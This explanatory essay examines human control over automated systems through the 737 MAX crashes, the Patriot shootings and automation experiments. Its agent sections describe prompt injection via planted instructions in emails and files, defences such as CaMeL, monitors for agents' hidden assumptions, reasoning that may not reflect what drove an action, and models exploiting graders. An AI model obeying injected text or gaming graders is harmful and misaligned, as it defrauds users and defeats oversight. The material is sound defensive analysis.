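| Before lift-off | The flight recorder logs the 21-degree difference between the sensors | No display of the difference |
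| First minute | The captain's control column shakes to warn of a stall | Messages that the two sides disagree on airspeed and altitude |
| About 2 minutes | The flaps come up and automatic trim pushes the nose down for 10 seconds | A heavier column and a descending aircraft |
| About 5 minutes | The flaps, lowered again in the meantime, come up, and MCAS activates repeatedly | A checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer reads while the captain trims the nose back up |
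| About 10 minutes | The captain hands over control, and the first officer trims too little | No briefing from the captain on the need to keep trimming |
| About 11 minutes | The aircraft crashes, killing all 189 people on board | |

Looking for another source, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. The controller answered 900 feet, while the captain's display showed 790 and the first officer's showed 1,040. But the controller's figure came from data that the aircraft itself transmitted, so it was not an independent check. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which this one lacked. The crew also did not know about MCAS, which their manuals left out.

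Control over execution had been enough the day before. A different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches to stop it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the captain then switched the system back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and left it off. KNKT notes that this crew had discussed the aircraft's earlier faults with an engineer, which may have helped them identify the problem.

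On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew apparently used the cutout switches too. But the nose was already trimmed down, and the switches also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder logged two short electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

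Investigators disagree about parts of this second accident. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report* (2022) quotes Ethiopia's transport minister as saying that the sensor failed immediately after take-off and sent faulty data. The NTSB concluded that the sensor's vane broke off after hitting something, most likely a bird. It also objected that Boeing had given all operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. If so, Ethiopian Airlines crashed despite knowing more about MCAS than Lion Air had.

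The remedy at execution saved one of the three flights with a bad reading. Three flights are too few to give a rate, and other things also went wrong. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. Boeing's own testing is more telling. To see how pilots would respond, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly in its simulator, without simulating the sensor failure that could set off MCAS. The test pilots therefore had no shaking column or disagreement messages to deal with, which means Boeing tested control over execution with good information.

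In the redesign, software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The difference on each accident flight was far larger. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation for each high reading and capped its total movement, so that pilots can always hold the nose up with the column alone. The sensor alert became standard, and pilots got new procedures and training. The FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Because Boeing changed gathering, execution and training together, the redesign does not show how much any one change helped. Engineers and regulators, rather than pilots, control information gathering through the 5.5-degree rule.

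The comparison with AI agents is limited. MCAS followed a fixed rule and could not choose which sensors to read, whereas an agent may choose its own sources. Two angle-of-attack sensors measure nearly the same thing, so subtracting one reading from the other exposes a fault, but a contract and an email can't be compared this way. The pilots had minutes at most to respond, while an accounts clerk can usually wait until the next day. Sensor faults are accidental, but someone may deliberately tamper with an agent's documents. Those documents can also contain instructions, which a sensor reading cannot.

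### When the evidence contains instructions

An agent built on a language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text. Someone can therefore put instructions in a web page, an email or a file and hope the agent follows them. This is called prompt injection. Chen and colleagues describe the agent's observations as "mixed-trust by default", because user intent, harmless content and hostile text may arrive in one stream.

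Asking a person to approve an agent's action is a weak defence against hostile text the agent has read, since that text may already have shaped the summary the person relies on. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that even a vigilant user can miss a manipulation that the screen does not show. Training a model to resist such text, or using a second model to detect it, makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. The paper proposes designing the system so that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action after an agent reads it.

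The simplest way to keep untrusted text from influencing what an agent does is to let the model pick from a fixed list of actions and never show it the results. A more flexible design, plan-then-execute, has the agent list its steps before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing one named address. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step, but it can still change what the email contains.

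Another design, suited to tasks such as finding this month's invoices in a folder, gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly counted as an invoice. The "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this design. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores what the quarantined model extracts under a label, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing the contents.

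This protects the plan, but the extracted value may still be false, such as a fraudster's account number. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind whose developers described it in 2025, also tracks the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) sets out the mechanism, which would work as follows for an invoice:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program: read the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, send the payment.
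2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the two values.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy accepts account numbers only from the supplier register, it blocks a number that came from an email.

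People control information gathering here by writing the policy in the fifth step. Even if the model treats everything in the email as true, the payment does not go out.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, however, that CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python that is hard to analyse before running, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. *CaMeLoT*, a successor from September 2026, addresses this kind of problem with temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, from October 2026, extends the approach to systems of several agents and expects the loss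 of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

An agent with a fixed plan cannot follow a lead, and better planning may not remove this limitation. If the invoice email mentions "our revised terms" and the plan has no step for finding revisions, the agent will pay the old price even without an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limitation in an agent that answers questions from databases, where the model cannot judge whether the query results are sufficient once it no longer sees them. The decision about when to stop looking moves from the agent to the plan, so whoever writes or checks the plan has to anticipate that the terms may have been revised.

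### Rules in place of vetting

One objection to human control over information gathering is that nobody can vet every source. If each of 1,000 invoices involves ten documents, a one-minute glance at every document would take about 167 hours in total, more than three times as long as approving the payments. Vetting every source would be completely impractical for an agent that searches the open web.

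But people can set rules for sources without looking at each one, as Boeing's engineers did with the two sensors. The finance manager might write four rules: account numbers come only from the register; an outside email may prompt a query but never change a payee; the file must contain every amendment in the archive; and if two sources give different prices, the agent holds the payment. These rules resemble standing permissions for actions, but they govern which information the agent may accept and from which sources. They take a few hours to write and apply to every invoice.

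The rules are only as reliable as the sources they name. On the 737 MAX, the electronics label a reading "valid" when the sensor's circuit is intact, even if its vane is bent or badly calibrated. Similarly, a supplier register can contain a wrong account number if a fraudster has persuaded someone to change the entry. CaMeL's tags would correctly show that the number came from the register, and the payment would go through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that lists of permitted and blocked items may be incomplete or out of date.

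Requiring two sources to agree helps only if they are independent. The Lion Air crew's second source for altitude drew on the aircraft's own data, and an invoice and a payment reminder from the same hijacked mailbox will agree even when both are fraudulent. When independent sources conflict, the rule doesn't show which is right. The MAX software responds to a conflict by switching MCAS off, which is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. A firm that holds every payment when its sources conflict will annoy its suppliers, and someone still has to examine the conflict.

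Omissions are the hardest to cover. If the supplier agreed to the lower price by telephone and nobody wrote it down, a rule about documents won't help the agent find it. If the manager forgot to list the folder containing the amendment, the agent can follow every rule and still miss it, and the file will look complete. The firm can look for such gaps by taking a random sample of paid invoices, including ones that seemed fine, and having someone search for evidence without using the agent's file. This takes a lot of work because a small sample can easily miss the errors. In the invented firm with 16 gathering errors in 1,000 invoices, a sample of 30 has only about a 39% chance of including any of them, while a sample of 150 has about a 93% chance.

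## Control over analysis

An agent that has a complete file must still interpret it. Suppose the invoice agent finds the March amendment, which lowers the price for "deliveries from 1 April". One consignment left the supplier's warehouse on 31 March and arrived on 2 April. The agent treats it as a March delivery and concludes that the firm owes the old price. That amount may be wrong, because "deliveries" could refer to the date of arrival.

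A person controls analysis if they can form, test or replace the assessment that a choice is based on. The clerk forms an assessment by working out the amount owed without the agent. The clerk tests the agent's assessment by looking up what "delivery" means in the contract, and replaces it by entering a different amount, which the agent must then pay.

An explanation alone gives the clerk none of these powers. A note that the old price applies "because the goods left the warehouse in March" helps the clerk see which date to check, but a clerk who cannot open the contract can only judge whether the note sounds plausible. If the screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", the clerk can block this payment but cannot correct the agent's reading of the contract, so the agent will probably make the same mistake on the next invoice.

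### From classification to action

Research on experts suggests that people often act on an assessment without weighing their options afresh, which makes control over analysis more important. In 1985, the psychologist Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the recognition-primed decision model to explain how fire commanders choose a course of action without comparing several. According to Klein's website, the model's most important claim is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option as the first one they consider.

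In the model, a commander first recognises a fire as a familiar type, which brings a usual response to mind. The commander may then imagine carrying it out. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* describes this step as a fast simulation, after which the commander goes ahead if the action seems to work, and otherwise modifies it, reassesses the situation or moves on to the next option.

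The evidence came from interviews with 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years of experience. Each described a difficult incident, usually from the past year, and the researchers examined 156 points at which the firefighter could have acted differently. At more than 80% of these points, the firefighter had recognized the situation as typical and taken the action that went with it. Firefighters showed signs of comparing two or more options at fewer than 12% of the points. In an account on the USDA Forest Service website, one of the researchers recalls that about 80% of the decisions took less than a minute, and that the commanders at first insisted they had never made any decisions.

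If experts work this way, whoever classifies the situation has largely chosen what happens next. A clerk who receives an invoice labelled "duplicate" is free to pay it but has little reason to, and has little reason to delay paying one labelled "final reminder". The EU's highest court took a related view of credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling. The model also makes it harder to separate automating analysis from automating choice, a boundary that some researchers consider critical.

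The evidence is limited, partly because the firefighters described their thinking afterwards and may have forgotten options they briefly considered. ShadowBox Training acknowledges that decision points are hard to define when one action follows directly from another. The commanders were also acting on their own classifications, so applying the finding to people who receive a classification from a machine is an extrapolation. The imagined test can also overturn a first impression, particularly if there is time for it. The claim is therefore most convincing for fast decisions in familiar situations, and less so for a clerk who has the contract and a day to read it.

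Experience also matters, because a commander with 23 years of firefighting can notice that a label does not fit, while a novice has few earlier cases to compare it with.

### Two Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a US Army system that launches missiles from the ground against aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them. Operators see the classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

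John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two ways of operating the system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it (level 5 on the ten-level list). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6). The logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are more likely to be misidentified.

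The first shooting took place in Kuwait late on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. They hit a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen.

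A human crew chose to fire in this case, and US Central Command concluded that they had acted in perceived self-defence and followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If a missile had been coming, firing would have been right. The error was in the classification, which the software based on the object's flight profile and its failure to answer the query. The classification criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the British board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

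The crew would have needed another source of information to question the icon. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

The board also thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. So a different decision at the choice stage might have saved the aircraft even if the crew had analyzed the situation no better. But people who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait.

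After this shooting, some units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. It could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders a chance to check again first. Hawley reports that on 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

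Central Command gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports its finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each site's report made operators at the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. This launch was deliberate, unlike the one in Hawley's account. The second look helped little in either case. Standby gave the commanders more time but no new evidence, and the two batteries relied on the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

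The operators' remaining power was a veto. Bode and Watts (2021) write in *Meaning-less Human Control* that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to use it in automatic mode. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to do so. Hawley considers this recommendation hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

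The high proportion of friendly aircraft in the sky was a good reason to doubt any single icon that marked a threat. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. The two mistaken shootings amounted to about one in 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units because there were so few real targets. A classifier can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

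### Training, procedures and equipment

It would be wrong to blame the Patriot shootings only on which stage people controlled. The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and several had nothing to do with how the crew and the software divided the work:

- **Identification equipment.** The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The board concluded that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the shooting. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
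- **Procedures.** There was a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the airmen could follow it only if they knew about the fault. The planners who wrote the return route had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.
- **Training.** Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

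The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the military's encrypted friend-or-foe identification mode, which had performed poorly in many exercises. It still judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success" overall.

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed for situation awareness decline. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified objects, but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) found that this information never reached operator training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills".

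More control over analysis might therefore not have helped these crews. An officer who does not know that the software makes mistakes has no reason to look for them. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that effective control requires both the technical means for adequate situation awareness and the expertise to understand the information.

The Army afterwards added a feature called Weapon Safe, which strengthens control over choice by requiring operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. Trainees also learn to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications, which gives them control over analysis. It is hard to tell how much either change has helped. According to Hawley, similar incidents were still happening by 2017 in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations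 they had not trained for.

Bode and Watts looked beyond the Patriot, cataloguing automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems and studying four systems in detail, all of which had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The machine does most of the work, but the operator has to notice, often within seconds, that a process they no longer carry out themselves has gone wrong. They want international law to require that operators understand how a system selects targets, understand the situation and are able to scrutinise the system's decisions, partly by using sources other than its output.

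Bode and Watts chose the four systems because of their failures, so their study cannot show how often operators catch a mistake. Two of the cases also show that people can get the analysis wrong. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew disregarded correct information on their instruments. In 2020, an Iranian operator mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the operator's air defence system was probably in manual mode. The operator had about ten seconds, could not reach superiors and seems to have lacked a good picture of the air traffic. A person with full control over analysis still needs time and independent evidence.

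### A brief check on a list of targets

A more recent military case is disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation into software called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the reporters that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

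According to these officers, a person often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten. If this is accurate, the check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman, but not that it had marked the wrong man. The officers would have had the power to reject any target while knowing almost nothing about why that person was on the list.

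The Israeli military denied this, stating that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. By that account, analysts control the analysis and the software only helps with gathering information. The two sides disagree about both what the software does and what people did with its output, and outsiders cannot check either. Lavender is therefore much weaker evidence than the Patriot shootings, for which official inquiries had access to wreckage, flight data and witnesses.

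### Assumptions that users never see

An air-defence system gives each object one label, but an AI agent on a long task makes many small assumptions that the user may never hear about. A research agent might drop incomplete records from a data set, which changes the population that the results describe. The choice may be reasonable, but the user might have wanted to make it.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors can find such decisions. A monitor is a language model that reads an agent's work and points out what the user should verify. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering. In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task document, and the monitor had to identify which behaviours of the finished program the document no longer specified. In SilentSwap, they changed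 five behaviours in each program so that it no longer matched its document but still passed its existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor saw only what came before the objection.

Sun and colleagues ran eight models, first on the raw material and then with a tool that sorts the evidence by activity and links each item to its source. All scores run from 0 to 1, but each row measures something different, so scores can't be compared across rows.

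| Part | What the score measures | Eight models, raw material | Same models, with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining how the behaviour changed | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

Even with the tool, the best monitors failed to cite any of the right evidence in 39 of the 100 real sessions. For three of the models working from the raw material, the average FeedbackTrace score fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. The tool raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code in SilentSwap from 0.43 to 0.57, but the model's score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

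These results may understate what monitors can do, because the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or set to low. The benchmark also can't measure how often agents make unmentioned assumptions, since every FeedbackTrace session contains a decision that the user disputed. A user with less time than a monitor and no tool for sorting the evidence would probably miss many of the same decisions, but the study did not test people.

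Sun and colleagues also built the tool into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. Codex disclosed all five key issues to the user with the tool and none without it. In one task, the plan did not specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases that a model finds) mattered more. Codex asked, and the user chose accuracy. Answering that one question gave the user control over the analysis. An invoice agent could similarly ask whether "delivery" means dispatch or arrival. However, five chosen cases only illustrate the idea, and an agent that asked about every assumption would soon become tiresome.

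### Reading and rewarding the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is the most obvious way to inspect their analysis. The clerk might read "goods dispatched 31 March, so the old price applies" and catch the mistake before any payment is made. The reasoning can also show which documents the agent relied on and which alternatives it considered.

An agent's written reasoning may not show what drove its action. A language model produces its reasoning the same way as its other output, and part of the input can influence the action without being mentioned in the reasoning. The model may also write a justification for a conclusion it would have reached anyway. If developers reward reasoning that looks good to a reader, they may get more presentable text without changing what determines the action.

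The clerk can treat the reasoning as a claim and test it against the record of what the agent did. That record also needs careful reading. When Sun and colleagues selected evidence, they counted an unconfirmed tool call only as proof of an attempt. The clerk can also change the fact that the reasoning cites, which applies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition to a single invoice. If the clerk changes the dispatch date to 2 April in a copy of the file and the agent still arrives at the old price, the date was probably not the reason.

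Developers can also try to improve the analysis during training. Outcome-based training rewards a model when its final answer is right, even if its reasoning was wrong. An agent that misreads two clauses but reaches the correct amount because the errors cancel out gets the full reward. Step-based training, which researchers call process supervision, rewards individual reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the result.

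*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential paper by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, compared training a grader on each step of a solution with training it only on final answers. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a model on these labels to grade solutions. When this grader picked the best of many attempts at a problem, its pick was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers.

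Step-based training did not become the standard method, though. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its researchers reported that they had tried rewarding steps, but found that steps were hard to define, that intermediate steps were hard to judge, and that the model could easily exploit the grader. Work on steps continued, and Sun and colleagues cite ReARTeR, a 2025 method that combines a numerical reward for reasoning steps with a written explanation, and AgentLens, a 2026 benchmark that examines how well coding agents work even when their programs pass the tests.

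Step-based training is appealing for oversight because people decide in advance what counts as a sound step, much as a manager can set rules for sources. But it has the same weakness as reading the reasoning, because the grader sees only the steps the model writes down.

### Recording a judgement first

A person can also make their own assessment before seeing the agent's. The clerk reads the contract and the delivery note and enters the amount owed before the screen shows the agent's figure. If the two differ, someone has to find out why. This protects the clerk from anchoring on the agent's answer and leaves a record of how often the two disagree and who is right. The firm could use that record to estimate catch rates, which are otherwise hard to obtain.

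Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, people using these three designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw explanations, but they still sometimes followed it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that adopts one should expect complaints.

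A study with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing its advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have become attached to their own answers. Recording a judgement first apparently made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

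The radiologists took no longer when they recorded their findings first, probably because they had to study the image either way. Invoices are different because a clerk who only approves payments would not read the contract. Suppose an independent assessment takes six minutes and comparing it with the agent's figure takes one. Doing both for 1,000 invoices would take about 117 hours, more than twice as long as approving the payments. Doing both for only the 50 largest invoices and a random 50 of the others would take a little under 12 hours.

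The remedy also requires time before the action. A Patriot crew with one minute and a symbol on the screen could hardly make a separate assessment first, but the engineers who wrote the classification criteria had years to make one.

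## Experiments on automating analysis and automating choice

An accident inquiry can establish what a crew saw and did, but not whether the crew would have done better with a different division of work. Experiments can test this directly. The most useful ones give some people an aid that describes the situation and others an aid that also tells them what to do, and make both aids wrong some of the time.

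### A description or a command

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested both kinds of automation with 27 pilots, in an experiment published in *Human Factors* in 2001. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status" display that described the icing, and nine had a "command" display that gave instructions for responding to it. The status display automated analysis, and the command display also automated choice, although pilots could ignore its instructions.

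An error by the aid is dangerous in this task because ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses. Lowering the nose is the normal way to recover from a stall caused by ice on the wing, but it can make a tail stall worse.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The loss was especially large with the command display and in types of icing that the pilots did not know well. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

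One plausible explanation is that a pilot who learns where the ice is still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as the display implies. A pilot who receives a command can skip that step. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The groups were small, and pilots who meet ice on 20 approaches in a row are probably more alert to it than they would be on an ordinary flight.

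Experiments with simulated military tasks had similar results. In 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury gave people imperfect help with identifying and engaging aircraft. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended decisions in different amounts of detail. When the aids were right 80% of the time, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, both kinds did harm when they were wrong. The same group had earlier found that wrong decision aids did more harm than wrong information aids in a battlefield task lasting 10 or 30 minutes.

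The difference between 80% and 60% suggests that people rely more on an aid that is usually right, and so do worse when it is wrong. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Loft and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulated air traffic control task in which participants judged whether aircraft would come too close to each other. Compared with working unaided, participants were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Both effects were larger with an aid that was 95% reliable than with one that was 75% reliable. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of how people accumulate evidence before deciding, and the results suggested that participants treated the less reliable aid as an adviser but let the more reliable one feed directly into their decisions.

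### How reliable a recommendation must be

Sarter and Schroeder's condition of perfect reliability is stricter than it needs to be, because a firm can accept some bad recommendations if the good ones help enough. Suppose a clerk decides correctly on 80% of difficult invoices without help. These invented figures follow the pattern of the experiments:

| Clerk's correct decisions | When the agent is right | When the agent is wrong |
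| --- | --- | --- |
| No agent | 80% | 80% |
| Agent supplies an analysis | 88% | 70% |
| Agent recommends a decision | 92% | 50% |

If r is the share of cases in which the agent is right, the clerk's accuracy is 88r + 70(1 − r) percent with an analysis and 92r + 50(1 − r) percent with a recommendation. The two are equal when r is about 83%, and above that, recommendations produce more correct decisions. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the clerk gets 89.9% of invoices right with recommendations and 87.1% with analyses.

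That calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly. If the agent's errors cluster among fraudulent invoices, mistakes on the invoices it gets wrong may cost far more than mistakes on the others. With r at 95%, the analysis becomes the better option once a mistake in a case the agent got wrong costs more than 3.8 times as much as any other mistake. The figures in the table will probably change too. If people depend more on an agent as it improves, the 50% will fall as r rises, so measurements with an unreliable trial version could make a recommendation look safer than it later proves to be.

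### Eighteen experiments and the lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who helped develop the four-stage model, named the lumberjack effect after the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, illustrates the effect with software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should usually reduce surgeons' workload and make them faster and more accurate, but leave them worse off when it makes an error.

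Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation (the overall ranking that rises with later stages and higher levels). Most meta-analyses average effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. Few of the 18 papers had reported any, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks:

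1. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom.
2. They ranked the same conditions by performance, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.
3. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau.
4. They averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero.

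Kendall's tau compares conditions in pairs. A pair agrees if the more automated condition also has the better performance, and disagrees if it has the worse one. With a correction for ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

τ ranges from −1 to +1. Suppose three aids with different levels of automation all stop working. People who had the two less automated aids then perform equally well, and people who had the most automated one perform worse. In two of the three pairs of aids, the more automated aid is followed by worse performance, and the remaining pair is tied on performance, so τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

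Tau says nothing about the size of a difference. A delay of half a second counts the same as a crash, provided both are statistically significant. Small experiments often miss real differences, and each one they miss becomes a tie, which can hide an effect. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
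| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All three averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). The other two results passed the usual threshold of 0.05 on one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction. On two-tailed tests, the p-values would be about 0.06 for manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness. Results also varied across experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it declined with more automation, four found no difference and two found an improvement.

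Onnasch and colleagues concluded that no intermediate level of automation gives the benefits without the drawbacks, contrary to earlier advice that moderate automation was best. Each increase in automation seemed to improve routine work but add some risk of trouble after the automation failed.

### The critical boundary

They then proposed that the most damaging increase in automation is the step from automating analysis to automating choice. In the six of the 18 experiments that included conditions on both sides of this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. They attributed this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions themselves, much as people remember words better when they have produced them. They advised firms worried about breakdowns to keep people at least somewhat involved in choice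 and execution.

The paper that reports the correlation of −0.90 gives individual results for manual performance after a breakdown for only two of the six experiments. They are *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). A correlation this strong would be a powerful argument for keeping choice in human hands if all six experiments supported it. Besides the experiments already described, the six include a 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell of people who supervise several drones.

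| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Manual, after breakdown | Situation awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crocoll and Coury | Students | +0.71 | – | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Airline pilots | +1.00 | – | – |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Military personnel | 0 | – | 0 |
| Rovira and colleagues | Students | +0.84 | – | – |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Students | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
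| Manzey and colleagues | Students | +0.91 | −0.82 | −0.71 |

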